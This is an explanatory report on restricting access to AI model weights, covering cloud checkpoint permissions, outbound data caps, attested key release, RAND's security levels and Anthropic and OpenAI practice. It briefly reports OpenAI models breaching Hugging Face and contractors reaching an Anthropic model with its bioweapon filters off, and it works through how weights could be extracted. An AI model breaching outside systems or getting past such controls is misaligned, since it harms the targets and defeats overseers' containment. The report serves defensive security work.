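A new training run can save checkpoints without permission to read them. An attacker who takes over the job partway through then cannot read the earlier checkpoints, but can still copy the current weights from the machines' memory.

Encryption complicates this arrangement on AWS. Programs usually upload a large file in parts. The AWS re:Post support article *Why can't I upload a large file to Amazon S3* explains that if a job uses a key from AWS's key management service, the upload fails unless the job has permission to decrypt, because S3 has to decrypt the parts before assembling them. A job with this permission still cannot download a checkpoint unless it also has read permission for the storage, but the key no longer provides a second barrier if someone grants that read permission by mistake.

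A company can restore part of the barrier by allowing a run to decrypt only its own files. This works because encryption requests normally identify the file. An AWS setting can cut the cost of these requests by up to 99 percent, but the requests then identify only the bucket, so the company can't limit decryption by folder.

Resuming a job requires more access than starting one. On SageMaker, a resumed job must specify the same checkpoint folder as the original, so a job with access only to a new, empty folder could not read the checkpoint it needs. Permission should therefore cover the whole run rather than a single job.

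Training runs can resume from checkpoints after planned interruptions as well as crashes. Customers can reserve processors for a fixed period, and SageMaker starts shutting down running machines 30 minutes before the period ends, according to AWS's *Training plans utilization for SageMaker training jobs*. A long run may then continue from its last checkpoint in the next reservation. A team that treated recovery as an emergency and required a person to approve each read would need that approval every time a reservation ended.

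Newer systems can recover from some failures without reading the bucket. AWS's *Announcing Managed Tiered Checkpointing for Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* (2025) describes one that keeps frequent checkpoints in the machines' ordinary memory and periodically copies them to the bucket for long-term storage. A company using such a system could reserve bucket reads for the rarer cases when the copies in memory are also lost.

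The company could then give the recovery step its own short-lived credential. Loading a 14 TB checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model within the 15-minute minimum requires:

14,000 GB ÷ 900 seconds = 15.6 GB per second

A one-hour credential lowers this to 3.9 GB per second. If the limit is too short, the load will be interrupted until the software gets another credential. This design suits a company that runs its own training software. SageMaker's built-in recovery uses the job's execution role, so a customer who relies on it has to give that role read access.

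### Fine-tuning from a shared base

*Limiting Access for a Training Job*, a guide from the storage company Tigris Data, gives a sample policy for one fine-tuning job. The job can read one dataset and a collection of base models, and write to a bucket of fine-tuned models. According to the guide, the job can run only during a three-hour window and from one network address.

The sample policy is broader than this description. The time and address limits apply only to the output bucket. Someone who stole the job's key could read the dataset and every base model from anywhere, even after the three hours, until the company replaced the key. Tigris Data advises replacing it when the job finishes. The guide also calls access to the output bucket "write-only", but the policy allows reading and listing there, so the job could copy other teams' fine-tuned models.

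A company could correct both problems without affecting the job by applying the time and address limits to every permission and confining the job to one base model and one output folder. The time window would need some extra time, because otherwise a job that started late or crashed near the end would lose access before it finished.

### Sweeps of hundreds of jobs

A sweep is a group of jobs, or trials, that train the same model with different settings to find which work best. Each trial can have its own identity, but this usually adds little protection because all the trials run similar code and start from the same base checkpoint. If 300 trials each save one checkpoint, an identity for the whole sweep can read 301 files, including the base. An identity for a single trial could read only two, that trial's checkpoint and the same base.

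The platforms' own tuning services already support one identity per sweep. SageMaker takes one execution role for a tuning job, and Google Cloud lets a customer name one custom account for all of a job's trials. A single identity also lets the trials share results. Some search methods copy the weights of a promising trial into weaker ones partway through, which separate identities would prevent.

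AWS's limit on credential requests should rarely delay a sweep. If 300 jobs each started on eight machines and every machine made a request at once, AWS would receive 2,400 requests, which would take four seconds at the limit of 600 per second. Requests that AWS services make to run jobs for a customer do not count toward the limit.

### Experiment tracking

A tracker that stores only pointers to checkpoint files needs no access to the weights, although its users then need their own.

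Storing pointers can conflict with a rule that lets training jobs write but not read. On S3, a program needs read permission even to look up an individual file's details, such as its checksum, so a tracker integration that looks up each checkpoint after the upload would fail. The training software can avoid this by calculating the checksum before it uploads the file.

### Evaluation and comparison of old checkpoints

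A routine evaluation needs to read one checkpoint and write its results to another bucket. The job specifies which checkpoint to test, so the scheduler can request a credential for that file alone. A SageMaker evaluation job that runs inside a private network also needs permission to set up network connections, and AWS warns customers not to narrow that permission. If they do, SageMaker's checks fail and it does not create the job.

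A researcher studying how an ability developed during training needs all 40 checkpoints of one run, so access can be limited to that run's folder. Comparing the final models from every run requires access to one file in each of 50 folders.

With consistent file names, the second comparison can run with narrow access. If every run's last checkpoint is called "final", one line in an AWS policy can cover the final file in every folder. The job can then read 50 files instead of 2,000. Those 50 may be the most valuable files in the bucket, though, so the credential should expire when the comparison ends.

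SageMaker copies new checkpoints from the training script's local folder to the bucket, but AWS says that if the script deletes a local checkpoint to save space, SageMaker deletes the bucket copy too. A team that wants to compare checkpoints later needs to keep separate copies or change the script.

### Deployment, rollback and separate accounts

A company can keep released models in a separate cloud account from its research. By default, research jobs then have no access to the release bucket, and production servers have no access to unfinished models. An identity that copies approved models from the research account to the release account needs access to both.

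The release side should copy approved checkpoints into the release bucket. If research jobs could write directly to that bucket, someone who took over one of them could replace a model that customers use. A release identity with permission to read one approved checkpoint avoids this. Similarly, on Google Cloud, a custom account in the destination project can copy the model, and the person who starts the copy needs permission to act as that account. AWS's managed Kubernetes service can give a job temporary credentials for another account.

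Encryption can block the copy because AWS does not let another account use the default key it manages for a customer. The company has to create its own key and allow both accounts to use it. Changing the key later would mean re-encrypting existing checkpoints, so it is easier to choose the key before training starts.

Model servers often need read access after launch. If a company removed that access once a server was running, it would have trouble when the server restarted or when heavy traffic required more machines. Some SageMaker servers handle many models and download each one the first time a user requests it, so they need to read the storage bucket while running.

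Rollback means returning to an earlier release when a new one goes wrong. A server role that can read only the newest file would prevent rollback until someone changed its permissions during the outage. Giving the role access to the last two or three releases adds little risk, because the company has already put those models into service. AWS's *Add or Remove Models* tells customers to give each new version a unique name and not to overwrite the old one, which a server may still be using. If the company follows this advice, the earlier file will still be available for a rollback.

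### When 41 files are almost as dangerous as 2,000

Counting files treats an early, half-trained checkpoint and the finished base model as equally valuable. If the base model accounts for 90 percent of the value in the example bucket, the narrow job can still read more than 90 percent of the value, even though it has lost access to 98 percent of the files. All 49 fine-tuning runs need the base model, so an intruder who took over any of them could copy it.

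Removing access to the base model once a job has loaded it would help only a little, because if fine-tuning changes all the weights, every checkpoint in the job's own folder is a modified copy of the whole model. The company therefore has to rely more on controlling who can start these jobs, what code they run and where their machines can send data. Limiting each job to its own folder still protects the other runs, which may include unannounced models.

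The 41-file limit can also fail through another confused-deputy problem, if a broker issues a credential for whatever run the researcher names in a job's settings. A researcher could submit 50 jobs, each naming a different run, and collect all 2,000 files without any job violating its narrow policy.

The broker has to check the person as well as the job. If a researcher works on three runs and the broker refuses requests for any others, their jobs can reach 3 × 40 + 1 = 121 files, assuming the base is in another run. Separate roles need the same protection, since a researcher who can pass all 50 roles can also reach every run. The company has to store the list of who works on which run where researchers cannot edit it.

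### Measured costs to research

No controlled study appears to have measured how narrower access to checkpoints affects research productivity. The evidence comes from companies' accounts of their own systems and from support documents, neither of which compares teams that have broad access with similar teams that have narrow access.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) contains the strongest statement of how restricting access can burden research. After its models breached Hugging Face in July, the company tightened security in its research systems, partly by reducing standing privileges. It says the work "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August, a significant number of jobs involving its Astra model were still paused until staff could move them to the new systems. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment research.

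This shows that tighter security can seriously disrupt a leading laboratory, but not how much of the disruption came from narrower permissions, because OpenAI also isolated programs that run untrusted code, restricted internet access and removed shared services. It made these changes within weeks to systems already in use. A company that introduced folder limits at the start of a project would probably face less disruption.

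Failed jobs are a more ordinary problem. AWS re:Post's *How do I resolve Amazon S3 AccessDenied errors in SageMaker AI* covers training jobs that fail because they lack storage permissions. The customer in its example had already attached `AmazonSageMakerFullAccess`, so even the broad default does not prevent these failures. AWS does not say how often they happen.

A missing permission can make a job fail after it has waited two days for processors. A training run that can't read its own checkpoint folder may work normally for weeks, until it crashes and can't resume. A team can find most of these errors by running a small test job under the same identity, saving a checkpoint, stopping the job and resuming it.

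Waiting for approval may cost more than failed jobs. For illustration, suppose that 60 researchers each request access twice a month and cannot continue until they get it:

- With a three-hour wait: 60 × 2 × 3 hours = 360 hours a month
- With a five-minute wait: 60 × 2 × 5 minutes = 10 hours a month

OpenAI built AccessManager to make such requests easier. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* says the system gives researchers access for a limited time. According to OpenAI, a researcher can search for a resource, and a language model suggests specific roles that would grant access to it. People check the suggestion, and some roles need approval from more than one person. OpenAI says this reduces dependence on broad, generic roles, but the published descriptions don't include waiting times or numbers of requests.

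Removing unused permissions can also break jobs later, though Google Cloud, which supplies a tool for finding such permissions, gives no figures for how often this happens. Rollback, like crash recovery, can be too rare to appear in the logs. If a service has a 10 percent chance of needing a rollback in any month, the chance that three months of logs contain no rollback is:

0.9^3 = 73 percent

A tool that automatically removes unused permissions would usually remove the one that rollback depends on. The company should list recovery and rollback permissions as exceptions, and practice both procedures so that the logs show the permissions being used.

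### The case for broad research access

Research is less predictable than running a finished product. After a surprising result, a researcher may want to examine a checkpoint from another team's run, but may not bother if every look at an old model requires a justification. Counts of failed jobs or access requests don't include the comparisons that researchers skip for this reason. Slow approvals can also weaken security, because researchers may copy checkpoints to a shared bucket to avoid asking again. In a team of five who all work on the same model, separate identities for each person's runs would add a lot of administration and restrict almost no one's access.

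The argument is much weaker for automated jobs. A scheduler already has a record of which run a training job belongs to and which checkpoint an evaluation will test, so it can request the right credential without asking a researcher to do anything. These jobs also run downloaded models and packages, often unattended, so their access is worth restricting even if every researcher is trustworthy.

A larger company can therefore start by narrowing access for automated jobs and leave researchers with broader access to ordinary experiments. It has good reason to require a request each time someone wants to open the files of its most valuable base models in a notebook. The company can narrow access further if approvals usually take minutes and researchers rarely need to make copies. If researchers start keeping private collections of checkpoints, it has probably restricted access too much.

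## Using weights without a general right to read them

A program that can load a weight file can also copy it, because the storage service can't control what the program does with the contents once they are in memory. Limiting a job to the files it needs therefore still leaves those files exposed, even if one is a valuable base model.

A company can add three further measures:

- It can keep the files behind a model server and let people query the model.
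- It can cap how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights.
- It can encrypt the weights and release the key only to a machine that proves which software it is running.

RAND (2024) argues that most uses of a model don't require flexible access to all of its weights. This is true of evaluation but less true of other research.

| Task | Served model | Outbound cap | Key release to approved software |
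|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of text answers | Works | Works | Works |
| Tests that compare answer probabilities | Works if the server returns them | Works | Works |
| Interpretability (study of a model's internal calculations) | Only measurements the server offers | Works if the results are small | Only with approved code |
| Fine-tuning | Only methods the server offers | Works if the new weights stay inside | Only with approved code |
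| Pre-training | Does not work | Works if the checkpoints stay inside | Only with approved code |
| Copying a model to another site | Does not work | Needs an exception | Works if the destination can prove its software |

### Querying a served model

Like an evaluation harness that queries a server, other programs and people who use a served model need no access to its files. Suppose the illustrative company moves its notebooks and evaluation jobs to a served model, and its tracker stores only pointers. The notebook, evaluation and tracker identities can then lose their read permissions, and the number of people who can reach the weights falls from 84 to:

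40 trainers + 12 deployment engineers = 52 people

This assumes that the server runs under the existing deployment identity and that notebook users who are not trainers cannot start jobs as the training identity.

Some fine-tuning can also work through a server. RAND proposes two functions for this, which only trusted researchers could use:

1. The researcher's program sends the server an input in the numerical form the model uses, and the server returns the results from the model's last layer.
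2. The program works out how those results should change and sends the changes back as gradients. The server traces them backwards through the model and returns the gradients for the input.

The researcher never receives the weights, but the security team still has to check that nobody can extract them through the functions. RAND points out that even a function that returns one weight at a time lets a user collect them all by calling it repeatedly. A function that accepts any loss formula (which computes the score that training tries to reduce) is also unsafe, because an engineer can write a formula whose score reveals the weights. As a result, the approved functions may not support a researcher's new training method.

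Interpretability researchers face the same problem more often. RAND notes that many popular debugging and interpretability tools give their users full access to the weights. A company could build a server that returns selected measurements of the model's internals, but engineers would have to extend it whenever a researcher wanted to measure something new.

Pre-training needs the weights themselves because each step changes them. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* explains that weights must be on research infrastructure for training, and that attackers could target this infrastructure and its credentials.

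A served model also needs its own access controls. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labeling companies used a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Nobody took any weights. Keeping the weights behind a server protected them from copying but did not stop the contractors from using models outside their assigned work.

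A company may also have to switch a server off. After its models breached Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. A team that could reach its models only through such a server would have had to wait.

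### Capping outbound data

An outbound cap makes the weights' size an obstacle to theft. Researchers can run any code they like on the weights inside a protected environment, but only a limited amount of data can leave it. For the 2 TB weights of a trillion-parameter model, the time needed to copy everything out is:

- At 100 MB per second: 2,000,000 MB ÷ 100 = 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours
- At 1 MB per second: 2,000,000 MB ÷ 1 = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days

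At the higher rate, a theft could start after the staff go home and finish before they return. At the lower rate, the company would have about three weeks to notice. That may still not be enough, since the thief who took METR's key used it for three weeks.

The cap has to cover all the machines together. If 100 machines could each send 1 MB per second, a thief who controlled them all could again copy the file in 5.6 hours.

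Most research can continue under a cap, because test scores, charts and text take up little space. Training and fine-tuning also work, provided that the checkpoints stay inside. Interpretability can be harder because internal measurements are bulky. If one layer of a model produces 16,000 numbers of two bytes each for every token, the raw measurements come to 32 KB per token. RAND suggests an allowance of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher, which would cover:

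1,000,000 KB ÷ 32 KB = about 31,000 tokens

Researchers would need to analyze the measurements inside the environment and take out only the results.

#### Compression and partial theft

A thief may not need the full 2 TB. Each weight in that file takes 16 bits, but RAND warns that versions with 4 bits per weight perform reasonably well. Code that can read the weights can also make the smaller version before sending it out.

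Part of a model may be useful too. Many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some sections of the network process each token. RAND says that perhaps 25 percent of such a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities. The table also includes a fine-tuning adapter, assumed to be 1 percent of the size of the full file.

| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 100 MB per second | Time at 1 MB per second |
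|---|---|---|---|
| Full file | 2 TB | 5.6 hours | 23 days |
| 4-bit version | 500 GB | 1.4 hours | 5.8 days |
| A quarter of the 4-bit version | 125 GB | 21 minutes | 35 hours |
| Adapter | 20 GB | 3 minutes | 5.6 hours |

RAND therefore advises companies to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. Such limits give little protection to adapters or small models, so companies have to protect these mainly by restricting who can read them.

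#### Legitimate bulk transfers

Companies sometimes need to move whole models, for instance to a new data center. Under a cap of 1 MB per second, a 14 TB training checkpoint would take 162 days to transfer, so the company has to allow exceptions. An attacker who could approve an exception could avoid the cap. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each transfer and the number of copies it will create.

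Cloud storage can also copy a file from one bucket to another without sending it through the machine that requested the copy, so a cap on that machine's network connection doesn't limit the transfer. The company has to block it separately, by restricting which buckets the machine's identity can write to.

Public services create another difficulty because answering users means sending data out. For its second-highest security level, RAND gives the example of limiting all outbound data from a protected installation to 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For a 2 TB model, that is:

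100 GB ÷ 31.5 million seconds = about 3.2 KB per second

At roughly four bytes of text per token, the installation's users would share about 800 tokens per second. A busy chatbot would need many installations or a much higher limit. If each installation had its own limit, a thief who got into several could copy a different part of the model from each. RAND says more research is needed to set the limit more accurately.

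The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about outbound caps. Some considered them extremely useful and thought they need not significantly restrict legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and said they would severely harm that work. Both views are plausible for different kinds of work. A cap is easy to apply in a cluster that sends out only test scores, and much harder where the same machines train models, copy them between sites and serve the public.

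Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* announced an early version of a cap on data leaving the company's systems in May 2025. The company hopes eventually to set limits low enough that stealing a model's weights before anyone detects the theft would be very difficult. It says the controls have already helped, because introducing them forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems and how. A company could do that work before setting a limit, without disrupting research.

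### Releasing the key only to approved software

Ordinary cloud encryption doesn't stop a job that has permission to decrypt the weights. Attested key release adds a check on the job's software. Attestation is a process in which a machine's hardware produces signed evidence of what the machine is running. In a typical design:

1. The company stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key in a separate key service.
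2. A machine loads its software into a protected area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of that software, which changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The hardware signs a report containing the fingerprint, using a secret that the chip's maker built into it.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
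5. If they match, the service sends the key in a form that only the protected area can open. The software then decrypts the weights there.

Someone with a run-as right can run their own code under the model server's identity and download the encrypted file, but the key service will not release the key to that code. The company has to worry instead about who can add software to the approved list. In a permission graph, those people would have a route to the weights even without permission to read the bucket.

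The method works best for programs that rarely change, such as model servers and standard evaluation jobs. A company could approve each new version as part of its normal release process. Training code may change several times a day, so waiting for approval would slow researchers down. The method suits notebooks poorly because they run whatever code the researcher types. Anyone using an approved notebook could copy the weights, and the notebook software's fingerprint would still match.

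An approved program can also contain a flaw. If a model server had a bug that let outsiders run code, as the MLflow tracker did, the hardware might still report the expected fingerprint because the program was unchanged at startup. RAND therefore wants the protected area to run only audited code that cannot output the weights or the key. RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict security review because they depend on so many packages.

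RAND's design is stricter than the typical one because the protected area creates the encryption key itself and is the only place that stores it. Taken literally, this would tie the encrypted weights to one machine, so a company with thousands of servers would need a safe way to share the weights among them. RAND leaves a similar question open for the specialized devices it proposes at its highest level.

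The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, the wider term for protecting data in this way while a program uses it, was an important next step. In mid-2024, RAND considered the technology for AI processors too immature for production and noted that existing versions did not protect against physical attacks. The hardware may have improved in the more than two years since. In February 2026, it was still unclear how well the method suits research. That month, Anthropic listed a study of using it throughout model development as a possible project, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026). By April, it had chosen two other projects.

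### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report describes the protection a company would need against increasingly capable attackers. Each level includes the requirements of those below it.

| Level and attacker | Copies of the weights | Authorized people | Interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: amateurs | Mainly in standard cloud data centers, encrypted | Relevant groups of employees | Access controls and logs |
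| 2: professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | On servers only, never laptops; the company prevents or searches for unprotected copies | Relevant employees, including the whole development team | Internal network and a physical security key |
| 3: criminal syndicates and insiders | A few centrally managed locations; researchers cannot make extra copies | At most 100, 50 or 20, depending on the type of access | No direct reading; only approved functions, capped output or an isolated network |
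| 4: standard operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate installations | No third parties; one or two people cannot reach the machines without further approval | Simple dedicated hardware, a cap on all output, and confidential computing |
| 5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network or tamper-proof devices | Nobody works with the system alone | At most 50 GB a month leaves the isolated network; the devices allow only fine-tuning and queries |

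The largest change for researchers comes at level 3. At level 2, they can still copy weights to another server if the copy has the same protection. At level 3, even authorized people cannot read the weights directly. They can instead use functions that the security team has approved, run their own code with capped output, or work on an isolated network in a room that storage devices cannot enter or leave.

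Level 3 also bars third-party services from accessing the weights. A commercial experiment tracker would break this rule if it kept uploaded checkpoints on its own servers, but not if it stored only their addresses.

The level 3 rules give companies a practical reason to use served models for routine evaluation. Direct access to the weights requires a security review that RAND says may cause significant delays, while ordinary queries to the model need no such review. A company could reserve direct access for the training and interpretability work that needs it.

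Some AI companies may not yet meet level 2. The speaker in FAR.AI's undated talk *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight* said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected this to decline. RAND said in 2024 that no company could achieve level 5 at the time.

RAND's later report on algorithmic insights, the techniques behind AI models, keeps the five security levels for weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these "weight security levels" to distinguish them from a new set for insights. They say a company protecting its insights also needs a suitable security level for its weights, but the two levels need not match. A company might choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

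### Whether the limits count service identities

At level 3, up to 100 people may run their own code where the output is capped, up to 50 may work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. RAND sets no equivalent limits for service identities.

A company that counted only the people named in its storage policy could therefore appear to meet the limits easily. The illustrative company's policy names three people, but 52 people, more than RAND allows on an isolated network, could still reach the weights even after the move to a served model. The limits make sense only if the company counts everyone who can reach the weights.

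Some of RAND's other rules also cover software. At level 2, the security team has to track which "individuals, devices, services, roles, and processes" have access, and remove permissions they no longer need. At level 3, the interface restrictions apply to every copy of the weights and to any code that uses them. RAND also says that "no one" should have persistent access at level 3, but its examples are about people, and it does not say whether a training job's standing read permission would break the rule.

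In its example of the 1 GB monthly allowance, RAND recommends a fixed maximum, such as 50, on the number of "accounts or identities" that receive it. Without a maximum, giving every job its own identity could defeat the cap. If a laboratory ran 300 jobs a day and each new identity received 1 GB, someone who controlled the jobs could take out a 500 GB compressed model in two days.

Even 50 allowances may be too generous for a 2 TB model. If attackers controlled all 50 accounts, they could copy the 4-bit version in:

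500 GB ÷ (50 × 1 GB per month) = 10 months

Over a year, the allowances would add up to 600 GB, or 30 percent of the original file. RAND's example for the total is less than 1 percent a year, which would be less than 20 GB. A company using both figures would need to limit the combined output as well as each account's output.

The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access. Some told RAND that weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens. Others called this reduction unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND suggests that safer interfaces can ease this conflict, since people who can only query a model pose much less risk to its weights than people who can read the files.

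### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published accounts of how they protect weights. These accounts mix current practices with plans, and outsiders can verify little of either.

| | Stated plans | Self-reported practice | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model servers in isolated environments; broad security improvements by July 2027 | Two-person approval and early outbound caps (2025); prototype isolated environments (2026) | Audits, certifications and penetration tests |
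| OpenAI | Trusted computing for AI processors | Approval by several people, private network links and outbound restrictions; stricter research environments (2026) | External teams that simulate attacks |

#### Anthropic

In its May 2025 report on ASL-3, the third of its AI safety levels, Anthropic says that any employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person. The access expires automatically. Similar temporary access would suit a researcher opening a valuable model in a notebook. However, Anthropic describes the rule as applying to employees and does not explain how it works for automated jobs.

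The standard also excludes insiders who have, or can request, persistent or time-limited access to systems that process weights. Anthropic aims to protect against "basic" insiders, whom it defines as people without such access. All 84 people with a route at the illustrative company would therefore be out of scope. RAND's level 3, by contrast, is meant to protect against insiders generally.

Anthropic has since tested much stricter arrangements. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments and run work in them to measure the effect on productivity, according to its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic (2026)). It put little effort into the corresponding physical security and has not published the productivity results.

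The company plans to run model servers in isolated environments "in the near future" and has begun introducing some of the other controls it identified. Starting with model servers makes sense because they do a narrower range of work than research machines.

Anthropic also built a prototype that checks whether a model's output came from a particular set of weights. This could reveal that someone had replaced or altered a model, but it would not stop anyone from copying one.

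#### OpenAI

OpenAI describes unreleased weights as the most important assets on its research infrastructure (OpenAI). According to Maginative, OpenAI requires several people to approve access to the weights, uses private network links and restricts outbound traffic. It also has undisclosed detection measures.

The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* lists trusted computing for AI processors among the protections OpenAI planned to introduce. A later OpenAI document on its work with governments says the company's protections include "hardware-backed security" (OpenAI). That phrase could cover many technologies, so it does not establish that OpenAI releases decryption keys only to approved software.

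The same document commits OpenAI to continuous oversight of all personnel with access to its models. Like Anthropic's approval rule, this commitment is about people, so a company can honor it and still have many automated jobs with standing permission to read weights.

OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face breach affect software more directly. According to SecurityWeek, the company isolated programs that run untrusted code and introduced a system that inspects the tokens its models process. These measures could make it harder for such programs to reach the weights, but OpenAI introduced them mainly to contain its models.

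#### Outside checks

Anthropic says that outside auditors reviewed an early design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. Anthropic also holds several security certifications and hires specialists to test its defenses. OpenAI uses external teams to simulate attacks. These checks are better evidence than a company's own description, but the companies choose how much of the results to publish. A general security certificate also does not show how many people or jobs can read a particular model's weights.

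Critics can test the companies' claims only against public information. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, argues that Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, which would include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three also provide cloud services, so their staff could have opportunities that an ordinary attacker lacks. The essay identifies a real gap to examine, but it is based on a reading of Anthropic's policy, not an inspection of its systems.

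Attested key release could keep the weights encrypted until they reach approved software, even on another company's machines. It would need to withstand physical attacks, though, because the cloud provider controls the building.

Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators who will have deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such work. These evaluators could check directly whether the company's actual permissions, including those of its service identities, match its stated rules.
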